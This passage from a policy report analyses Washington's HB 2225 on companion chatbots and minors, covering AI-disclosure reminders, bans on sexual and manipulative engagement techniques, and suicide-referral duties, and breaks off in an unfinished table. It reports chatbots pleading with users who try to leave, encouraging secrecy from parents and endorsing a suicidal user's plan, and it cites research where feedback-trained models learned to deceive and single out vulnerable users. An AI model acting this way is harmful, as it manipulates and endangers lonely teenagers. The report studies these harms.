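Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argued that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge or gossip about them, and confiding tends to increase emotional closeness. A reminder that the listener isn't human might therefore encourage a teenager to reveal more. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reported that they were also concerned that these disclosures lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

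The researchers' most serious concern is that reminders could cause distress. A lonely user may take comfort from a chatbot but feel sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder draws attention to that fact. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warned that reminders might increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in someone who feels they have nobody else, including a wish to "join" the chatbot. One young person who died had expressed such a wish in a final message. That message does not show that a reminder caused the wish, and the researchers presented the danger as a possibility that needs study.

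*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, found emotional attachment in about a fifth of the posts and described disillusionment among some users over the chatbot's artificial nature. It did not test whether reminders made this disillusionment more common.

### Experiments with adults

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a notice very close to Washington's. The researchers instructed a chatbot to treat each participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified, then asked 2,610 adults to chat with it briefly about a real conflict they had had with another person. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human".

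The banner had no detectable effect. The two groups differed by less than 0.08 of a standard deviation, a very small gap, on trust, perceived quality and willingness to use the chatbot again. Participants who saw the banner were about as convinced that they were in the right and about as willing to repair the relationship as those who did not see it.

A more specific warning, that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, did reduce trust and willingness to return, but only slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. Participants still felt as understood and cared for, and the chatbot's advice influenced them about as much.

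*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar pattern with political persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The researchers measured their support for it on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
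| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label didn't make participants feel noticeably less warmly towards the chatbot either, probably because it told them nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to AI. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose gave them new information and halved the chatbot's influence. A comparable notice for a companion chatbot might explain that the company benefits when users keep talking. HB 2225 doesn't require such a notice, and the experiment doesn't show that one would work, because political persuasion is too different from companionship.

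A notice in the chatbot's own words may have more effect than a banner. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated the behaviour of companion chatbots. Statements about being an AI made the chatbots less likable and reduced cognitive trust, which is roughly a user's confidence that the chatbot is competent and reliable. The study did not report a reduction in affective trust, which is more emotional.

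There is less evidence about time spent. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who learned the chatbot's persuasive aim wrote slightly more messages after the compulsory part of the chat than those who saw no label (3.4 versus 3.0). In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, giving the chatbot a relational persona increased total time in sessions by about 11%, but the experiment did not measure the effect of reminders.

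The two label experiments are good evidence that an AI banner does little in one short conversation, but they don't measure the effect of seeing the same notice every hour for months. With repetition, users might slowly absorb the message, or they might learn to dismiss it without reading.

### Studies of minors

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 284 American children aged 11 to 15 each read two conversations between a student and a chatbot about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, promising that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone.

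On a five-point scale, the children rated emotional closeness at 3.62 for the warm chatbot and 2.83 for the neutral one. Trust differed less, at 3.95 for the warm chatbot and 3.64 for the neutral one. The difference in perceived helpfulness was not statistically significant. Among children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the neutral one. On average, those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one.

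These results give legislators some support, since the chatbot that acknowledged its limits seemed less close. But the researchers changed the whole style of the conversation, so the statement about feelings may have contributed little to the difference. The children also read someone else's chat instead of having their own. An hourly pop-up in an otherwise affectionate conversation might not have the same effect.

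The other study gives some support to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's view. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. The researchers could not verify anyone's age. They had also searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample offers very little evidence about any teenagers whom this knowledge protected.

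Neither study shows that an hourly notice would help or harm a minor. Laestadius wants researchers to study when chatbots should show reminders and when they should withhold them, but HB 2225 doesn't let operators postpone a notice. A notice due at 6 pm must appear by then, even if a girl has just written that the chatbot is the only one who listens to her. The operator can still use gentler wording, suggest that she talk to someone she trusts, or show the notice earlier in the hour.

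## What sexual and emotional behaviour does the law forbid with minors?

Because a notice doesn't change the rest of the conversation, section 4 also restricts sexual content and "manipulative engagement techniques", the law's term for behaviour that starts or prolongs an emotional relationship with the user. The law gives eight examples of these techniques but leaves many words in both rules undefined.

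### Sexual content and "suggestive dialogue"

HB 2225, as passed by the Washington State Legislature, requires reasonable measures to prevent "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue with minors". Sexually explicit content ordinarily means graphic descriptions or pictures of sex. Suggestive dialogue is broader and includes flirtation, innuendo and scenes that stop just short of explicit. If a chatbot character tells a 14-year-old that he can't stop looking at her body, the remark describes no sexual act, but few people would doubt that it is suggestive.

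The rule applies whether the chatbot or the minor raises the subject. The chatbots in Juliana Peralta's case introduced sexual content themselves, but an operator must also plan for a 16-year-old who asks for it.

The Future of Privacy Forum called the term "suggestive" inherently subjective and warned that operators might moderate more strictly to reduce their legal risk. Sex education could be the first subject they restrict. An explanation of how to use a condom is neither graphic nor flirtatious, but the law has no exception for health information, and an operator might find it cheaper to block the whole subject. Fiction is also difficult to moderate because "come closer" is harmless in a ghost story but suggestive in a bedroom scene, and a filter that only looks for banned words would miss the difference.

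An operator can avoid some of these judgements by adopting a stricter rule that is easier to test. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 bar ChatGPT from first-person sexual roleplay "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit". A tester can usually tell whether a chatbot is playing a lover, even when people would disagree about a single sentence. Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay on teenagers' accounts.

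Some companion apps would need much larger changes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the most popular in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Linky and HiWaifu displayed sexualised content on the first screen, whether or not the user looked for it. Linky also delivered unsolicited messages offering nude pictures, though the researchers could not always tell whether a chatbot or a person had written them.

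### The eight techniques

The lines in this table are invented. Context could change the answer in most rows.

| Listed technique | A line that would probably breach the rule | A similar line that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "Come back tonight. You know you'll need someone to talk to." | "Your essay draft is saved if you want to finish it tomorrow." |
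| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "You're the most amazing person I've ever met. I could talk to you forever." | "That's a strong opening. The second paragraph needs an example." |
| Mimicking a romantic partner or building a romantic bond | "I've missed you all day, my love." | "It sounds as if you really like him. What might you say to him?" |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | "You're going? I'll be all alone again." | "Good night, and good luck in the match tomorrow." |
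| Outputs designed to promote isolation, exclusive reliance on the chatbot or similar dependence | "Your friends will never understand you the way I do." | "That argument sounds painful. Is there another friend you could talk to?" |
| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's keep this between us. Your mom would only get angry." | "It's hard to tell your mom. Do you want to practise what you'd say?" |
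| Statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest a need to return often | "You don't need a break. Check in with me every hour." | "A break is a good idea. The story will be here when you get back." |
| Soliciting gifts, purchases or other spending as necessary to keep the relationship | "If you don't upgrade, I'll forget everything about us." | "You've used today's free messages. They reset at midnight." |

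Some of the rules are narrow. The rule on simulated distress applies only when a user signals a wish to leave, use the chatbot less or delete the account. If a chatbot greets a girl on Monday with "I was so lonely all weekend" and she hasn't signalled such a wish, her family would have to rely on a different rule. The rule on spending covers only purchases presented as necessary to the relationship. An app can still sell a new jacket for a character, as long as the character doesn't threaten to leave if the user doesn't buy it.

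The Future of Privacy Forum thought the rule on prompting users to return could cover ordinary features, such as a reminder to continue a conversation. A reminder about an unfinished essay seems safe because it doesn't offer companionship. A message such as "Emma is waiting for you" would be hard to defend if Emma is a girlfriend character.

The law makes no exception for fiction here, just as it makes none in its rule on claims to be human. A chatbot that reads Romeo's lines to help a student rehearse a school play is probably not building a romantic bond with her, but one that plays her boyfriend every night for months almost certainly is, even if both characters have invented names.

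### An open list with a possible limit

HB 2225 lists the eight techniques after the word "including", which ordinarily means that they are examples and others can count too. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Paradot and Replika all had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character, and that reaching a new level could unlock more "intimacy". The law doesn't mention levels, but a court could easily see them as a technique for prolonging an emotional relationship.

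The words before the list may limit it to techniques that cause the chatbot to start or "prolong an emotional relationship". Suppose a homework assistant that has never discussed anything personal with a boy advises him to hide a failed test from his parents. The operator could argue that the advice broke no rule because there was no emotional relationship to start or prolong. The boy's family could reply that the legislature already decided that all eight listed techniques start or prolong such a relationship. The comma before "which cause" gives the family some support because it makes the phrase read as a description of the techniques rather than an extra condition. For a technique that isn't on the list, the family would almost certainly have to show a connection to an emotional relationship.

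The law's wording describes the chatbot as the one engaging in the relationship, so the family might not have to show that the child became attached. The chatbot's declarations of love might be forbidden even if the teenager found them ridiculous.

Operators must take measures to "prevent" sexual content but to "prohibit" manipulative techniques, and the rule on claims to be human uses both verbs. This smaller difference in wording could also matter if an operator argues that a written policy is enough to prohibit something. That argument seems weak, because the operator must also "implement" the measures, and a policy that the chatbot routinely ignores has barely been implemented.

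### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence on these techniques concerns how companions respond when users say goodbye. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. An AI model posing as a user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app and judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative.

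On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 attempts. A companion chatbot can therefore let a user leave without pleading, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to tell which design choice is responsible.

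The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or keep talking.

| Jessie's tactic | Jessie's reply, shortened | Average time spent after it | Average messages sent after it |
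|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something more | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
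| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages participants sent after the most effective reply. They stayed only about 80 seconds longer, and a chatbot that promises "one more thing" naturally gets at least one more response. Curiosity explained the effect of that hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, but participants didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

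HB 2225 covers some of these tactics more clearly than others. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is close to a textbook violation of the rule on simulated distress. The hint at something more was the most effective tactic, but it simulates no distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment, so a family would have to argue that it was designed to discourage a break or that it counts as an unlisted technique. Companies also have little commercial reason to give it up. In a further experiment with 1,137 adults, participants found the hint more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to abandon the app.

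These experiments show that a single sentence can make an adult stay longer in a conversation with a stranger, but they did not include minors or measure dependence. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests that it works without a bond. An appeal to guilt might work better on a teenager who has talked to the same character for a year, but the study did not test this.

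### Newer audits and tests on teenagers' accounts

Rauh and colleagues found similar replies when they told each of the five apps in their audit that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi asked them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". Replika asked why they were cancelling "our chats". HiWaifu's character made a mildly guilt-inducing remark but then walked away. These were single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way.

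The audit's more useful findings concern what the apps do outside the conversation. Paradot told users it was creating memories of them, then showed a sales pitch to anyone who clicked to see those memories. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screen. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day. HB 2225 restricts the "use" of manipulative techniques, and that wording seems broad enough to cover notifications and payment screens as well as the chatbot's own words. The researchers did not examine how the apps treat different groups of users, so the audit doesn't establish what minors would see.

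In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media worked with experts from Stanford to assess Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Its tests used accounts set up to look like teenagers'. In testimony to a US Senate committee that September, Common Sense Media (2025) said that such products claim to have feelings and are built to maximise engagement.

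Its latest assessment covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. OpenAI had promised to curb friend-like behaviour, but the group concluded that ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person". According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), the teen version had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep users talking, but it still invited them to stay in other ways, including during a crisis.

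ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that OpenAI said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts to parents but not the friend-like talk, because teenagers get the restricted version whether or not a parent has linked an account. The finding about friend-like talk is weaker, however, because Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its testers agreed with one another, which matters for a judgement about tone, and because it receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

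Families have described more serious behaviour. In testimony quoted in Ruckle's slides, Adam Raine's father said his son had wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it. He said ChatGPT told his son not to and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the testimony is accurate, a similar reply would raise questions under HB 2225's rules on both isolation and secrecy. Ruckle's slides also mention a chatbot that suggested how to lie to parents.

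### When nobody designed the behaviour

A chatbot can learn to plead with users without anyone telling it to. During training, a developer can have a model generate many replies and score them by how users react, such as whether they click a thumbs-up or how long they stay. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the score is time spent, "one more thing" scores higher than a plain goodbye because users stay for 98 seconds instead of 16, so the model will tend to produce more lines like it. The developer may notice only that the average session has become longer.

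Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models trained to win positive feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An operator that tested such a model with confident, cheerful users might therefore miss how it would manipulate a lonely 14-year-old.

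This creates a problem for the three rules on praise, isolation and breaks, which all contain the words "designed to". An operator can argue that "designed" requires a purpose and that nobody intended the chatbot to discourage breaks. A family can answer that the operator chose to train the chatbot to increase the time users spend on it, and that the purpose of such training is to produce statements that keep teenagers talking. The family's position would be much stronger if the operator had found the behaviour in its own tests and left the chatbot unchanged.

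Rauh and colleagues used a definition of manipulative design that applies "regardless of designer intent". Washington's legislators did not add such a phrase, so a court might well require some evidence of purpose. This matters most for the rule on praise, which Fisher Phillips summarised as a bar on "providing excessive praise". The rule is narrower than that summary suggests, because a tutoring chatbot that calls every answer brilliant breaks it only if the praise is designed to create attachment or prolong use.

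The other five rules don't mention design. They cover prompting a minor to return for companionship, playing a romantic partner, acting hurt when the minor says goodbye, encouraging secrecy and demanding money to keep the relationship going. Any of these can breach the law even if the behaviour came from training and nobody at the company expected it, though the operator would have a defence if it had taken reasonable measures.

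### What an operator could do

The most direct measure is to change how the model is trained. An operator can leave the time users spend out of the training score and give low scores to replies that use any of the eight techniques. This addresses the cause, but a company that builds its app on another developer's model may have little control over training.

Any operator can write system instructions, which a model receives before a conversation begins. OpenAI's instructions for minors forbid the model to use romantic language, claim to have feelings or encourage emotional dependence. The model also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had listed the cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the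 model. Other features can work against such instructions. Teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, according to Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*.

An output filter is a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Filters are especially practical for goodbyes, which are easy to recognise. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", to find them in real conversations. An operator could use a similar list to trigger a stricter check or substitute a short, neutral farewell. A filter on the chat won't catch a notification that tells a child her companion misses her, so someone has to review notifications too.

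Tests need to include long conversations. A chatbot that breaks the rules once in 200 replies will look safe in a short test, but if violations occur at random, a teenager who receives 200 replies in an evening has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Chatbots may also do worse as a conversation goes on. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often responded appropriately to clear mental health prompts in short conversations, but their safeguards weakened in longer ones.

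An operator could adapt the method in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026). Juneja and Lomidze created nine simulated users with problems such as depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and a clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions. Each simulated user first made small talk with Replika to build a shared history, then raised a risky subject in a conversation of up to 15 turns. A second AI model checked that the simulated user stayed in character.

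In a study of 1,674 exchanges between Replika and simulated users, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of its replies and caring in 20.7%, while disapproval was almost absent. Replika often mirrored or normalised dangerous statements when it should have challenged them. The simulated users were not specifically teenagers, and the study tested for harm in general rather than for Washington's eight techniques. To prepare for HB 2225, an operator would need to test its chatbot with simulated teenagers who say goodbye, ask for secrecy, complain about their friends and run out of money.

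Records of these tests would help an operator show that its measures were reasonable, but they would also document any problem it found and ignored.

### Are the rules too vague to follow?

The Reason Foundation argued in February 2026 that terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" would turn lawsuits into disputes about tone, context and intent. It expected operators to restrict harmless conversations in response, and wanted legislators to regulate concrete product features that a company can test. The Future of Privacy Forum also noted that "excessive praise" has no definition and could cover much harmless praise. Most parents would be pleased if a coach told their shy 13-year-old that her first poem was wonderful, even if it was an exaggeration.

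The Reason Foundation also proposed an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts even if it broke a rule. An operator would have qualified by taking reasonable steps to disclose that its chatbot was AI, stop it from claiming to be human and refer suicidal users to help. The defence would not have applied to violations of the rules on sexual content and manipulative techniques, the two rules that the Reason Foundation had criticised as vague. The final law contains no such defence.

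Research on manipulation gives some idea of how much people disagree when applying these categories. When De Freitas and colleagues had two people judge the same goodbyes, their agreement on each app was between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rauh and colleagues found more disagreement in an open category for manipulative designs that didn't fit their other questions. Annotators disagreed on 12% of those cases, twice the average rate, often over when a common practice becomes manipulative. One dispute was over a character who thanked the user for a purchase.

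These judges were researchers who had discussed their categories beforehand, so a jury might agree less often. Still, the results suggest that the objection that the law is too vague is much stronger for some parts than for others. Most people could recognise a chatbot that begs a child to stay, pretends to be her boyfriend or tells her to keep a secret. "Excessive praise", "suggestive dialogue" and any technique not on the list are harder to identify.

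More precise rules would be easier to follow but also easier to evade. If the law banned only the words "don't leave", a chatbot could keep a minor talking by offering "one more thing" instead. The law also requires operators only to take reasonable measures, which leaves room for an occasional borderline compliment from the chatbot. These points don't settle whether the wording is unconstitutionally vague.

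### Secrets that protect a child

The rule against encouraging secrecy could cause harm if a parent is dangerous to the child. One of Common Sense Media's test personas was Amara, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. If she asks whether to tell her father that she has spoken to a school counsellor, the safest answer may well be no. A gay teenager whose parents might throw him out could face a similar problem. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that the rule would be difficult to apply in cases of family conflict or abuse and noted that the law doesn't define "trusted adult".

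The text can be read to allow a protective answer. For example, a chatbot can help Amara reach the counsellor or a child abuse hotline without urging her to confide in her father or encouraging her to hide anything. The phrase "parents or other trusted adults" also suggests that legislators were thinking of parents as people a child can trust. The operator could also rely on the opening words about emotional relationships, because advice that sends a child to another adult makes her less dependent on the chatbot.

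None of this is certain, because the rule refers to "parents" without any exception. A cautious operator may therefore program its chatbot to answer every such question with "talk to your parents", which would be dangerous. An explicit exception for abuse would have prevented this. Without one, operators would do well to write their own, with advice from child protection specialists, and record their reasons.

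### Teenagers who rely on a chatbot for support

Some teenagers may lose something they value. The Reddit users studied by Namvarpour and colleagues said AI companions gave them comfort and recognition, and a place to explore their identity or rehearse relationships. In many of the same posts, they also reported dependence and disruption to school and social life. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for a technology policy think tank, argued against content restrictions and blanket bans. It favoured parental controls and safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools.

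Much of HB 2225 fits that description of a targeted safeguard. A chatbot can still listen to a lonely teenager, take his feelings seriously and talk to him again the next day, but it can't tell him that he needs nobody else. Most of the forbidden behaviour serves the company more than the child, and an isolated teenager would probably lose little if his chatbot stopped asking for money or acting upset when he went to bed.

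Romance is a harder case because some teenagers value romantic relationships with chatbots, and the law applies whether or not a particular relationship does harm. Operators may also make their chatbots cold to be safe. This would probably disappoint the children with the least support elsewhere, since those who preferred the warm chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment tended to be more troubled.

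Changing a companion's behaviour to comply with the law could hurt teenagers who are already attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues noted that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023. An operator could cause similar distress if it waits until January 1, 2027 and then makes a teenager's affectionate companion polite but distant overnight. It could reduce that risk by making the changes gradually before the deadline and explaining them in advance.

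## What must happen when a young user talks about suicide or self-harm?

An operator must have a procedure that detects when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks about self-harm and refers that user to help, such as a suicide hotline. It must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm or explaining how to do it. The operator must publish the procedure and a yearly count of referrals. These rules, in section 5, cover users of every age. They don't require anyone to tell a child's parents or a person to read the conversation.

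### What section 5 requires

Under Section 5 of HB 2225, as passed by the Washington State Legislature, an operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it "maintains and implements" a protocol for recognising and responding to self-harm and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide). A written policy that hasn't been built into the software wouldn't be enough. Some companies may have very little in place already. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, a study of 25 chatbots, all ten general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companion platforms did.

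The protocol must include "reasonable methods" for identifying expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, "including eating disorders". The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this definition left operators unsure which signals to look for, especially when a user only hints at self-harm. A teenager who starves herself may not think of it as injury, but the operator must still look for it because the law mentions eating disorders. BakerHostetler advised operators to be aware of other unconventional forms of self-harm, including psychological harm. This advice is cautious, since the law mentions only eating disorders.

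Questions that signal an eating disorder are hard to tell apart from ordinary questions about food, as the Future of Privacy Forum also pointed out. A 15-year-old swimmer might ask what to eat before a race, and another girl might ask the same question because she wants to eat as little as possible. A person would probably ask why she wanted to know. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posing as teenagers asked two chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. The chatbots typically listed advice without asking for context.

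Once the operator detects a risk, the protocol must provide "automated or human-mediated responses" that refer the user to appropriate crisis resources, "including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". An automated message that gives 988, the number of the national crisis line, is therefore enough for a suicidal user. The word "including" could mean that every referral must name a hotline or text line, or that these are examples of appropriate resources. The difference matters for users who are not suicidal. For example, a chatbot that refers a girl with bulimia to her doctor without mentioning a hotline complies only on the second reading.

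The last part of the protocol concerns what the chatbot writes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, with higher rates among younger adolescents. Nobody checked these self-reports against chat logs, but the share is high enough to suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases in court.

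The text of HB 2225 does not prohibit companion chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, although the law firm Fisher Phillips told businesses that it does. A chatbot can ask a boy whether he is safe, explain the warning signs of depression or help him write to a school counsellor. An operator that followed the firm's summary might program its chatbot to change the subject when a child began to confide in it.

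### How legislators softened the rule on content

The draft filed in December 2025 required the protocol to "prevent" content "encouraging or describing self-harm", with no mention of reasonable measures. The House softened this requirement before passing the bill in February.

| Version | Duty concerning self-harm content | Where the referral count goes |
|---|---|---|
| As filed, December 31 | Prevent content "encouraging or describing self-harm" | The operator's website |
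| House committee, January 23 | The same | The attorney general, once a year |
| House-passed, February 17 | Take reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm" | The operator's website and app |
| Final text, March 11 | The same | The same |

The House lowered the level of effort that clause requires, so a single harmful reply no longer proves a violation by itself. The House also narrowed the content it covers, because "describing self-harm" could have included a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* or a health lesson on why some teenagers cut themselves. The final wording covers instructions and encouragement.

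The first change is a loss for families, who would have had a much simpler legal case under the original wording. But no developer can guarantee that a language model will never write certain things, and an absolute duty might have led operators to block all discussion of suicide and self-harm. The second change protects useful conversations and probably does little harm to minors.

The committee's version would also have required a notice telling anyone who sought medical or mental health advice that the chatbot is not a health care professional. The House dropped that requirement in February as well, according to the Washington State Legislature's records.

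### What the law leaves out

An operator can make the referral that section 5 requires without telling the child's parents or having an employee read the message. For example, if a 14-year-old tells a role-play character that she wants to die, the software can recognise the message, display the number for the 988 crisis line and return to the story.

Section 5 has no separate standard for minors. It doesn't require operators to notify parents or have a person follow up, though California took up parental notice later in 2026. The chatbot doesn't have to end or pause the conversation, or check a few minutes later whether the user is safe. Operators need only use "reasonable methods", whereas Oregon requires clinical best practices. The Future of Privacy Forum expected Washington's looser wording to allow more variation between companies.

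The referral duty is also narrower than the legislature's stated aims. Section 1 mentions responding to self-harm, suicidal ideation "or emotional crisis", but section 5 omits emotional crisis. A boy who writes that he can't stop crying and hasn't slept for days may need help urgently, but the law requires the operator to give him a referral only if he also expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

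Section 4 still applies during a crisis if the operator knows the user is a minor. It requires the operator to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling the minor to hide their feelings from their parents or to rely only on the chatbot.

### How detection works

A chatbot can detect risk in two ways, and many products combine them. The developer can train the model itself to recognise a crisis and answer with care, or run a separate program called a classifier. The classifier scores each message for how likely it is to express suicidal thoughts. If the score passes a threshold, the system shows a referral or changes how the chatbot responds. Lowering the threshold catches more users in danger but also flags more jokes, song lyrics and complaints about homework.

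Direct statements about suicide are the easiest to catch. According to the research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, chatbots have become much better at responding to simulated teenagers who openly say they want to end their lives. But adolescents often reveal suicidal thoughts indirectly, casually and gradually. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, all ten therapy and companion bots responded at once to explicit suggestions of suicide or violence. But three of the ten, including both companion bots, supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity", a phrase that a list of banned words would also have missed.

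Sometimes a child's messages are alarming only when read together. A girl might say on Monday that she has quit the swim team, say on Wednesday that she gave a friend her favourite jacket, and ask on Friday how long people grieve. Common Sense Media (2025) called such signs "missed breadcrumbs" and found that every chatbot it tested overlooked some of them. It attributed this partly to chatbots treating each message separately. A system that scores the whole conversation could catch more of these signs, but it would have to keep and analyse more of what a child writes.

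Fiction makes real risk harder to identify. A student writing a story about a suicidal character may get a hotline number she doesn't need, while another student may use a story to disguise a real request. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens included a persona named Priya, a 13-year-old who asked how to injure herself more seriously. When ChatGPT redirected her, she said the request was for a school project, then reframed it as a cooking question. Without the earlier messages, the cooking question would have seemed harmless.

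Teenagers also take back what they have said. One tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it was all a joke. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but also removed the disclosures from its memory at the tester's request, so later conversations would have started without any record of these warning signs.

Long conversations make detection harder still. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* noted that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This is a particular concern for companion chatbots, which people normally use for long conversations.

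### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when few users are at risk. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. The detector flags 90% of these at-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
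| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, about 12%, are at risk. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of the users who are not at risk, but there are so many of these users that most of the flags are wrong.

The detection rates are invented, but the 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT, apparently the latest such figure from a large operator. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT failed to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. If that rate applied to all 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate, about 108,000 people a week would go without a referral.

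ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026, and by September the company claimed more than a billion. If the rate is still 0.15%, a billion users would include 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. That estimate leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide, and it doesn't separate minors from adults. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story about that report, gives figures for time spent and breaks taken, but none for conversations about suicide.

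A false alarm matters much less if the user only sees a hotline number than if it leads to a call to a parent or a visit from the police. Most of the 9,985 users in the example would ignore the number, and a few might find it useful later.

### What the published count can and cannot reveal

Operators must publish the number of "crisis referral notifications" they issued in the previous calendar year. A high or low number doesn't show whether the protocol works. Each of the three hypothetical operators below has a million users, 1,500 of whom are at risk, and sends one referral to every user it flags.

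| Operator | At-risk users detected | False alarm rate | Referrals | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
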